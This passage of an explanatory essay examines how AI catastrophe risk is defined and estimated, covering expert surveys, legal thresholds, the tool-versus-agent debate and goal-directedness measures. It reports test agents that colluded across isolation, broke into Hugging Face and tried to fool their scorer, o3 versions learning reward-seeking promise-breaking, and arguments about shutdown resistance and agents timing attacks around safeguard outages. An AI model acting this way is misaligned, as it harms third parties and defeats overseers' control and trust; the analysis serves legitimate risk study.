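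The 18 risks also can't simply be combined into one probability, because they overlap heavily. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation and did not ask the experts for a combined probability.

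### Why the two surveys differ

Different definitions explain a large part of the gap between the Delphi figures and LEAP's forecasts of a global catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths, and losses of money or freedom alone don't qualify.

Different thresholds don't fully explain the gap between the two panels' estimates. LEAP's smaller event has the same $100 billion threshold as the Delphi study, but a death threshold of 50 instead of a million. The LEAP experts gave that event roughly a 16% chance by 2031, counting every kind of AI risk. The Delphi experts gave four separate risks more than 16% by 2030, including weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. If both panels held the same beliefs and considered only deaths and money, the Delphi figures should have been lower. Harms that LEAP's question leaves out, such as the collapse of democracy or losses that build up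 gradually, may explain some of the difference. The Delphi experts also had to assume that nobody would add safeguards, while LEAP's question had no such condition.

The rest probably comes from the panels and the methods. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts study AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, that some volunteered, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. The study also reports means, while LEAP reports medians. If eight experts give a catastrophe 2% and two give it 50%, the median is 2% but the mean is 11.6%, which is high enough to put the risk among the 18. The choice of average could matter a good deal, because the experts disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level. The team has published its data, so other researchers can check.

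The answer form may also have raised the estimates. Someone with no firm view who spreads 100 points evenly over five boxes gives catastrophe a 20% chance. Even with safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, as you would expect if some experts were reluctant to leave the catastrophe box empty. This is a guess, because the study had no comparison group that used a different form.

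### Experiments with wording

Other surveys have tested such effects directly. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and gave different wordings to random groups. The group asked when machines could outdo people at every *task* gave the 2047 forecast for full automation mentioned earlier, and the group asked about every *occupation* gave the 2116 forecast. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first, or only slightly later.

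The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Before giving a date, the second group had to consider four jobs, such as surgeon, and name one that machines would take over last. Thinking about a hard case may have made full automation seem further away. The first group was also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, but it is hard to believe that this accounts for decades of the gap.

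The form of the answer also affected the estimates. Researchers who named the year by which the first milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached put it 17 years away on average. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years.

For extinction, the wording made less difference. In one group, 47% of researchers gave at least about a 10% chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In another group, 51% gave at least that chance to the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, and the extra condition should have lowered the figure. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but perhaps describing a way for the disaster to happen made it easier to imagine.

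The most extreme result comes from members of the public, in an experiment cited by Grace and colleagues. Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Those who first saw the odds of some very rare events gave much lower estimates, and the answers differed by almost a factor of a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their answers may vary less. Still, any survey figure for a rare disaster should come with the exact question and the answer format.

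### Deciding whether AI was the cause

Even with a precise threshold and deadline, a definition must specify what counts as caused by AI. Suppose criminals use a language model to write malicious software and shut down a power grid with it. Sixty people die, most of them in a hospital whose backup generators fail. A definition that requires an "AI malfunction" would exclude this case, because the model did what the criminals asked. Whether AI "directly caused" the deaths is doubtful, because the criminals' decisions and the broken generators came in between. Courts could disagree about whether the model was a "proximate cause", meaning one close enough to the harm to justify legal responsibility, because they could disagree about whether someone else's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation. The model clearly "contributed to" the deaths, but that term is broad enough to also include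 a translation program if the criminals used one for their ransom note.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes LEAP's global catastrophe in one place as "directly caused by AI" and in others as "AI-related", which is much broader. The experts also disagreed about what to count. Those who attributed most of the total catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every possible route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

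AI's involvement in a catastrophe is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, though the first group may be right that AI will be involved in everything. Electricity plays a part in nearly every modern disaster, but few people would call them all electrical disasters. If forecasters attribute to AI every catastrophe that involves it, AI's share of the risk will approach 100% as its use spreads, whether or not AI makes the world more dangerous.

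A better test is uplift, the change from the baseline risk. If the criminals could have written equally good software themselves in another week, the model made little difference. Uplift also depends on which baseline is chosen. If the criminals would otherwise have used a rival company's model, the uplift from this model is close to zero, while the uplift from AI as a whole may be large. A regulator judging one company therefore needs a different baseline from a forecaster judging the technology.

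Some of the Delphi experts ran into this problem. One asked whether harm should be measured in absolute terms or relative to a world without AI, and gave the example of a statistical formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate the kidney function of certain patients, who then miss transplants, and dozens or hundreds may die each year. But the alternative could be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover. If so, removing the formula might save few of them.

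PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes another panellist, who called the question "severely flawed" because it ignored benefits. If 200 designers who each earn $50,000 a year lose a year's work to AI, the loss is $10 million, even if everyone else gains. By the same reasoning, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe on the study's scale, as would a million deaths.

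Forecasters can avoid deciding which catastrophes AI caused by comparing the total risk in scenarios with rapid and slow AI progress. With rapid progress, the median LEAP expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute's summary doesn't give the matching figure for slow progress, but if the 2% risk from AI is about 30% of the total, the total is around 7%. Rapid progress would then add about eight percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because a world with rapid AI progress may differ from a slow one in other ways, such as having more rivalry between governments.

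The choice of causal rule also affects which dangers look most urgent. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a 9.1% chance of a catastrophe in which people lose control of artificial general intelligence, and a further 16.9% chance of other AGI-related catastrophes, including nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or worse. A rule that counted only loss of control would leave out nearly two-thirds of the total. For disasters from which humanity could not recover, however, the estimates are almost equal, at 5.7% for loss of control and 6.0% for the other catastrophes.

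### Legal definitions

Legislators have also had to choose a rule. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

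| Definition | Deaths | Money | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | at least 50 | $100 billion | "AI-driven" |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million | over $100 billion | harm from one of 24 AI risks |
| Metaculus, larger event | at least 1,000 | $200 billion | "precipitated by AI malfunction" |
| SB 53 | more than 50, counting serious injuries | over $1 billion | "materially contribute" |

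The definitions imply very different exchange rates between lives and money. Dividing each monetary threshold by the matching death threshold gives $2 billion per death for LEAP, $100,000 for the Delphi study and $20 million for California's SB 53. American regulators usually value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million, so SB 53 is closest to ordinary practice. The Delphi study's definition is far easier to meet through financial losses than through deaths, and the reverse is true of LEAP's.

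SB 53 has low thresholds but counts only certain kinds of incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition would normally exclude thousands of separate frauds, however much they cost in total. It would also normally exclude an accidental error in software that runs a power station, although LEAP's forecasters considered errors in infrastructure one of the most likely sources of a major AI disaster. The law also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, which is a simple version of the uplift test.

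Other laws use different tests for causation. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", including any in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death. Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, harm done by another person counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

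Under SB 53, the attack on the power grid would probably not count, because the criminals planned and directed it themselves and used the model only to write the software. If they had told an AI agent to shut down the grid and left it to find its own way in, the same 60 deaths could meet the definition.

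## Whether self-motivated machines differ in kind from tools

California's SB 53 distinguishes between criminals who shut down a power grid using software from a language model and criminals who leave the whole attack to an AI agent. The victims are the same in both cases, so the distinction makes sense only if a machine that pursues a goal adds to the danger. Kartoun left open whether it does. Some people think such a machine is just another tool, others think it can do harm in a way no tool can, and a third group thinks it differs from other tools only in degree. Some in the third group have tried to measure the difference.

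### Simple tools and the people who hold them

Kartoun's own examples suggest that the machine is just another tool. In a letter in Communications of the ACM, Kartoun lists the poison gas of the Nazi death camps alongside swords and knives, and says that "Even the simplest devices can be the riskiest". In each case, people chose the victims. Parnas also treated AI as ordinary technology, reasoning that an AI system is a program, and that a program that does damage is a badly designed or badly checked product.

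Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, read the history of technology much as Kartoun did, and concluded that the people who control a technology are more dangerous than the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this view more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also respond to the well-known story of a machine so intent on making paperclips that it uses up the world's resources. They argue that companies give a system important work only after it has done well at minor work, and that a machine that took its instructions so literally would fail at the minor work.

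The historical examples show that malicious people with simple equipment can commit mass murder, which nobody disputes. They don't show that a machine would be safe in the absence of malice, because everything on Kartoun's list needs a person to use it. The argument about trust is stronger because it predicts that companies should discover a badly directed machine early, while it can still do only minor damage.

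### Harm by success

The mathematician Norbert Wiener put the opposing view in *Science* in 1960. He warned that people who build a machine they can't interrupt in time should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. A tool does harm when it breaks or someone misuses it, but a machine with a purpose can also do harm while working perfectly, without anyone's ill will, if its purpose differs from what its owner had in mind.

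Suppose a telephone company tells an agent to reduce complaints. The agent could fix billing errors, or it could make the complaints page hard to find. Better engineering makes breakdowns rarer, but a more capable agent would also be better at hiding the page. An inspector looking for faults might not find any, because complaints would be down.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) extended the argument to purposes that sound harmless. He claimed that a chess-playing robot, unless its designers took special precautions, would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to acquire resources, because more computing power would help it win more games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012, arguing that almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation.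 An analyst could therefore expect conflict without knowing the system's exact goal.

However, chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and none has resisted being switched off. They consider only moves on the board, which don't include preventing a shutdown. Skill at pursuing a goal is therefore not enough to produce Omohundro's drives. The machine also has to represent the world outside its task, including itself, and be able to act in that world. An agent built on a language model can meet both conditions, which makes the argument harder to dismiss than it once was.

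Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks developers should avoid building self-motivated machines. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is, without trying to bring anything about. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, Oliver (2026) quotes a warning from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that companies whose systems set their own goals are seeding "a new silicon species" that will compete with people for resources.

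The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees. His *What Does AI Want?* answers its title question with "nothing much". He and Simon Friederich had argued in *Philosophical Studies* that developers select AI systems roughly as breeders select domestic animals, for traits such as obedience. If so, there is little reason to expect AI systems to have the instincts that natural selection gave wild animals. This is a good reply to those who describe AI as a new species, but a weaker one to Wiener, because his machine can do harm without instincts if someone specifies its purpose badly.

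### The tool-versus-agent debate

The usual version of the distinction between tools and agents comes from a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He defined both as systems that first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then shows the result to the user in an understandable form, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and nothing would lead the program to trick anyone into accepting it. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and he expected artificial general intelligence to work as a tool by default.

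Armstrong (2012) objected in *Tools versus agents* that the safety of such a tool depends on its summaries. A driver can judge a route by looking at a map. But a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing a particular politician, and people could judge it only through the program's own summary. If the program selected summaries that people would agree with, it might favor persuasive ones over accurate ones.

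Some commenters on Armstrong's post thought he had turned the tool into an agent without saying so. One argued that a real tool only reports which plans score highest and doesn't try to get them accepted. That is right if the score ignores the reader's reaction. But developers now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the reader's reaction often affects the score.

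*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that tools will lose out to agents for economic reasons. If a person accounts for half the delay in a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed, and the pressure to remove the person grows as the program improves. If a clerk needs five minutes to check a loan that a program assesses in ten seconds, removing the clerk makes the process 31 times faster. By then, the person may not be much of a safeguard either. Gwern recounts that in chess tournaments where people could consult programs, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

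Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to read, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that can't. An agent can always refrain from acting, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler instead expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. Together they could do everything people wanted, including developing new services, but none would have long-term goals of its own. Drexler thought developers could prevent the services from colluding by making them different from one another and restricting communication between them.

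In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), an online discussion held a few months after ChatGPT's release, one participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing systems that generate answers, but judged that Gwern was winning because companies were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. By 2026 Gwern's economic prediction had clearly come true. His claim about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models learned much of their ability by predicting text rather than by acting, though developers have since relied heavily on training in which models attempt tasks. Karnofsky's separation still holds wherever a system asks permission before each step, but answering those requests takes up the user time that Gwern wrote about.

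Drexler's prediction fits how companies use agents better than one might expect. They mostly run agents on separate tasks with limited budgets, and an agent usually stops when its task ends. But his safeguards against collusion depend on developers applying them.

### A measure of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" offers a way to avoid drawing a sharp line between tools and agents. People may treat a system as having beliefs and goals if doing so helps predict its behaviour. Treating a system this way hardly helps with a stone, helps a little with a thermostat, and helps a great deal with a chess program, whose next move is much easier to guess by assuming that it is trying to win than by studying its code.

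MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a formula. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decision to study (left or right) and a goal the mouse might have (getting the cheese).
2. For every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, work out how a mouse with that goal would behave if it were otherwise as random as possible.
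3. Find the level that best predicts the real mouse, which here is 80%, and take the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. The result is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
4. Subtract the result for random guessing, ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

The mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

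The same steps work for a thermostat that decides once a minute whether to turn on the heating. In this example, the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and the goal is to bring it closer to 20 degrees. In the chess example, the program faces a position with 30 legal moves.

| System | Candidate goal | Score per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that is right 80% of the time | getting the cheese | 0.19 |
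| Worn thermostat that is right 80% of the time | a room at 20 degrees | 0.19 |
| Thermostat that is always right | a room at 20 degrees | 0.69 |
| Thermostat with its wires reversed | a room at 20 degrees | 0.69 |
| Chess program that plays the only winning move | winning | 3.40 |
| Chess program that plays one of ten winning moves | winning | 1.10 |

The chess program can score higher because picking the right move out of 30 by luck is much less likely than picking the right setting out of two. If ten moves would win, knowing the program's goal is to win narrows the 30 possibilities only to ten, and the score falls. MacDermott and colleagues saw this in an experiment where simulated agents had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the goal area, success became weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. The thermostat with reversed wires gets full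 marks because the formula also counts systems that reliably do the opposite of the goal, though the researchers note that such systems could be given a negative score.

The scores for separate decisions add up. A 40-move game in which every position had exactly one winning move among 30 would give the chess program about 136 points, and the thermostat would pass that total in a little over three hours. The total therefore measures the amount of evidence for a goal and does not measure how clever or dangerous the system is. To know what a system might do, a risk analyst also has to know how many different situations it can handle.

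The formula has other limits. It needs a list of candidate goals, and an agent pursuing a goal that isn't on the list can look aimless. Nearly any behaviour looks purposeful if the list includes the behaviour itself, so the researchers say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The scores also hold only for the circumstances of the test. Finally, the method requires trying out other behaviours in the same environment, which is easy for a mouse in a simulated grid but much harder for an agent on the internet.

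*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) deals with changed circumstances more directly, defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If the thermostat were connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would still switch the machine on when the room was cold, making the room colder, so by this test the thermostat alone isn't an agent. (The engineer who designed it would have wired it differently, so the thermostat and engineer together might pass.) A chess program that searches through moves would play differently if its owner entered new rules for the knight, while one that had only memorised good moves would not.

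MacDermott and colleagues object that this definition sorts systems only into agents and non-agents, and that it requires the analyst to label parts of the causal model by hand. But the definition is more useful for assessing risk because it concerns how a system responds to changes. People often want to know what a system will do after they change something, for example by adding a safeguard.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

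In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had been trying to do. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

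The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at finding ways into software. Each task required an agent to obtain a secret code by exploiting one particular flaw, but an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks could not be solved that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board that one agent had set up, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of one internal research model, which the investigators describe as highly persistent.

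Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the secret codes. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a code improperly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the codes. Instead they spent days working on ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

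To predict this behaviour, an observer would need to know the agents' goals and mistaken beliefs, which is much more than anyone needs to know about a thermostat. This is why the intentional stance suits these agents so well.

To study motives, the investigators had other AI agents label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
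|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

Some of what the agents did doesn't fit the simple explanation that each wanted to maximise its own score. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn from the result. One hesitated because it still had a very large budget left, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another dropped a similar experiment because the risk to its own task seemed too high. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which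 may explain the volunteering, but the investigation did not cover the causes in training. An analyst who assumed the agents were purely selfish would have predicted the cheating but missed much of the cooperation that made the attack possible.

The agents generally knew that the attack was out of bounds. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it would be social engineering (manipulating people to get in). These objections rarely stopped the activity. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

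In 2017, a researcher used the task of filling a cauldron to show how hard it is to give a machine the right goal. In 2023, a participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's prediction pointed out that a robot running on a language model would presumably fill the cauldron without flooding the room. Modern models do understand most instructions well. The agents in the ExploitGym test also understood their instructions, but they went ahead anyway, which is closer to the opposite of the literal-minded obedience in the paperclip story.

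Observers can fit the incident into either view of AI. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, called it "exactly what has been predicted". Somebody who regards AI as normal technology could answer that people at OpenAI set tasks that turned out to be impossible, launched tens of thousands of agents at once and failed to keep them apart. Both descriptions are accurate. But the incident counts against the idea that a badly directed machine will reveal itself while it can do only minor damage. These agents revealed themselves during a test, but only after they had broken into another company.

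Wijk and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of the evidence about motives at length. They didn't have time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5% or so of the agents involved, produced the labels, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The researchers also couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In addition, the reason a machine gives for an action, like the reason a person gives, may not be the real cause.

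### Testing for reward-seeking

An experiment can avoid the last problem by changing what a model believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automatic, scores a model's attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it thinks the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, nobody can tell which of these a model has learned just by watching its behaviour.

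The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other's said the opposite. The researchers used training instead of putting the claims in the prompt because a capable model might not have believed a prompt, or might have recognised a test and acted accordingly. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

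| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

These figures allow a rough test of Dennett's idea. Suppose there are equal numbers of both copies, and an observer who knows which documents a copy has read predicts that it will always do what it thinks the grader rewards. For the late version, this observer would be right about 89% of the time, while someone who ignored the documents and always predicted a kept promise would be right 52% of the time. For the early version, they would be right 58% and 68% of the time, respectively. Assuming that the model pursues this goal therefore makes predictions much more accurate for the late version but less accurate for the early one. The formula by MacDermott and colleagues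 gives a similar result, with scores of about 0.35 for the late version and 0.01 for the early one on a scale that ends at 0.69.

The later version may just have absorbed the documents better. To check for something like this, Højmark and colleagues also set other parties' preferences, such as those of users and developers, against each other in 14 coding tests. The grader's influence tended to grow during training, while the others' influence changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, they compared an open model from OpenAI with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

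The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The invented documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies broke the promise much less often after reading them. The researchers regard reward-seeking as a tendency that a model may show in some kinds of task but not others.

The results complicate the comparison with domestic animals. Breeders can select only for what they observe, and the grader in these experiments checks only part of what a model does. A model that has learned to get high scores from the grader will seem obedient as long as those scores match what the developers want.

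### What AI wants, and what a risk estimate needs

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has changed his mind about whether machines want anything. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a three-hour conversation in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that AI will kill everyone. Gowers mainly argued then that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill people, and he doubted that it had any. He now thinks most of his earlier arguments are ones that people come up with when they first think about the subject, and that others already have answers to them.

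In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, Cheung quotes the position Gowers has since reached. Gowers defines wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", explicitly excluding felt urges. He puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%", and considers the Hugging Face incident and others like it proof beyond reasonable doubt. Cheung compares this to judging that a cat wants to come in because it scratches at the door.

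The agents' behaviour supports Gowers's claim, but the claim is modest. If Boudry means desires like those of an animal, he can say that AI wants nothing much, and Gowers can say that it certainly has wants, without the two disagreeing about any observation. On a very broad reading, Gowers's definition might even include a thermostat. Risk then depends almost entirely on which aims a system has and how far it will go to fulfil them.

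Whether such a system is conscious, and whether it feels desire as a person does, is a separate question. Neither the transcripts nor the promise-breaking experiment can settle it. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its private reasoning when it discovered the message board, but language models learn from text by people, who write that way when they are excited. The experiment measured only what the models did. The answer would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat the machines, but much less for estimating the harm they might do, because a break-in hurts the victim just as much whether or not the intruder felt anything.

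A risk estimate needs a description that predicts a system's behaviour, especially in situations that haven't come up yet. The system's inner workings can still matter to that prediction, even if its feelings don't. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Their measure can't separate the two, because both behave the same way while a grader is watching. They could behave very differently once no grader has any power over them. MacDermott and colleagues think that studying a network's inner workings might one day reveal its goals more reliably than watching its behaviour, but that research was at an early stage when they wrote.

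A record of past failures is enough to describe many machines. If engineers repair a faulty part in a cruise control, they can expect that fault to become rarer. In June 2026, before the attack, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages. In early July the company paused some of its tests and moved to a fresh copy of the system the agents had misused, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. This would have surprised someone who counted the June problem as a fault that OpenAI had fixed, but anyone who assumed the agents were trying to pass would have expected them to look for help again, because some of their tasks were still impossible.

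## How the calculation changes when the machine pursues goals

Engineers can calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a machine's parts because nothing chooses which part fails or when. An agent that pursues a goal, whether or not it has wants in any deeper sense, can choose both, and it can look for another way to cause a failure after engineers have repaired the first. The same failure rates can then give a badly wrong estimate of the chance of an accident.

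### Two safeguards and four routes

Suppose a company puts two safeguards on an AI agent, either of which is enough to keep it out of the customer records. Each safeguard is out of order for 1 hour in 100, and they fail independently, so both are out of order at once for 1 hour in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). If the agent tries to open the records by mistake at a random moment, the chance that neither safeguard stops it is also 1 in 10,000.

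Now suppose the agent needs the records to finish its task and can tell when a safeguard is out of order. It can wait until both safeguards are out of order, and its attempt will then succeed. Both are out of order about once every 10,000 hours, or every 14 months, and if each hour is independent of the last, there is a 58% chance of at least one such hour within a year. The engineers measured the safeguards correctly, and both are still out of order in 1 of every 10,000 hours, but an attempt now has a 100% chance of success because the agent waits for one of those hours to make it.

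Waiting also produces fewer failed attempts that could serve as warnings. Agents that acted at random would fail about 9,999 times for every success, while the agent that waits may make only one attempt. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only once the chance of success reaches a chosen level. A more patient attacker sets a higher level and succeeds more often, so nobody can work out the success rate from the defences alone.

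Safeguards in ordinary machines can also fail together. A flood can stop two pumps at once, and engineers have standard ways to include such shared causes in the calculation. Unlike a flood, an agent may change its plan when the company changes the safeguards, so a figure for the shared cause can go out of date as soon as anyone acts on it.

Choosing a route has a similar effect to choosing a moment. Suppose there are four ways to do the same damage, and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time on three of them and 20% on the fourth. An attempt on a random route succeeds (1 + 1 + 1 + 20)/4 = 5.75% of the time, while an agent that knows the odds takes the weak route and succeeds 20% of the time. The table shows how these rates change if the company improves its defences, or if there is a second weak route.

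| Chance of success on each route | Random attempt | Agent that picks the best route |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 20% | 5.75% | 20% |
| Same, with the three strong routes closed completely | 5% | 20% |
| Same, with the weak route cut to 1% instead | 1% | 1% |
| 1%, 1%, 15%, 20% | 9.25% | 20% |
| Same, with the weakest route cut to 1% | 4.5% | 15% |

Closing three of the four routes does not lower the success rate of the agent that chooses its route. If two routes are weak, repairing the weaker one halves the success rate of random attempts but reduces the agent's by only a quarter, because the agent switches to the other.

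But the agent has to know which route is weak. An agent that wrongly favours a strong route succeeds only 1% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made this kind of mistake when they worked hard to fool a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make. An analyst therefore needs to estimate what an agent believes as well as what it is trying to do.

### The dispute over terrorism

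Risk analysts had already argued about this with human attackers. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of terrorist attacks with 28 biological agents. It used event trees, diagrams that branch at each step of a possible attack and give each branch a probability. Engineers had long used such trees for reactor accidents, but in this assessment experts also supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions, such as which pathogen to use.

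In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council said that treating these decisions purely as random events was a "fundamental problem". It said the probability that an intelligent adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists can see how the government prepares. If an assessment ranks anthrax first and the government responds by buying vaccine, anthrax becomes less attractive and the ranking is out of date. The committee also found mathematical errors in the assessment, and advised against using it for decisions until the department had corrected its faults.

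The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* proposed three kinds of replacement. The first keeps the tree but has the terrorist pick the branch expected to do the most damage. In the second, the government chooses its defences, the attacker responds, and the government then uses those defences to limit the damage. The committee acknowledged that this model was very conservative, because the government always prepares for the worst attack. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions.

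Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the formula behind several official methods for assessing risk. It multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the damage. Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations between these factors. Attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed and do a lot of damage, so the probability of an attack depends on the other two factors. Cox also objected that the resulting scores cannot be added across targets and do not show how best to divide a budget. Cox recommended predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence on that basis.

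Some analysts disagreed. Brown and Cox quote a 2010 article by Barry Ezell and colleagues, who held that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural disasters in this respect. This seems right about probability, since a well-informed analyst can give odds on what a terrorist will do. But if somebody uses those odds to choose a defence, the choice may change the odds.

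Brown and Cox also show that the best defence can depend on what an attacker can find out. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people, but the government can cut that to 100,000 by defending against one plan, or to 200,000 by defending against both. The attacker picks the plan more likely to work.

| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker can't do research | Expected deaths if the attacker can learn whether B would work |
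|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Divide between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

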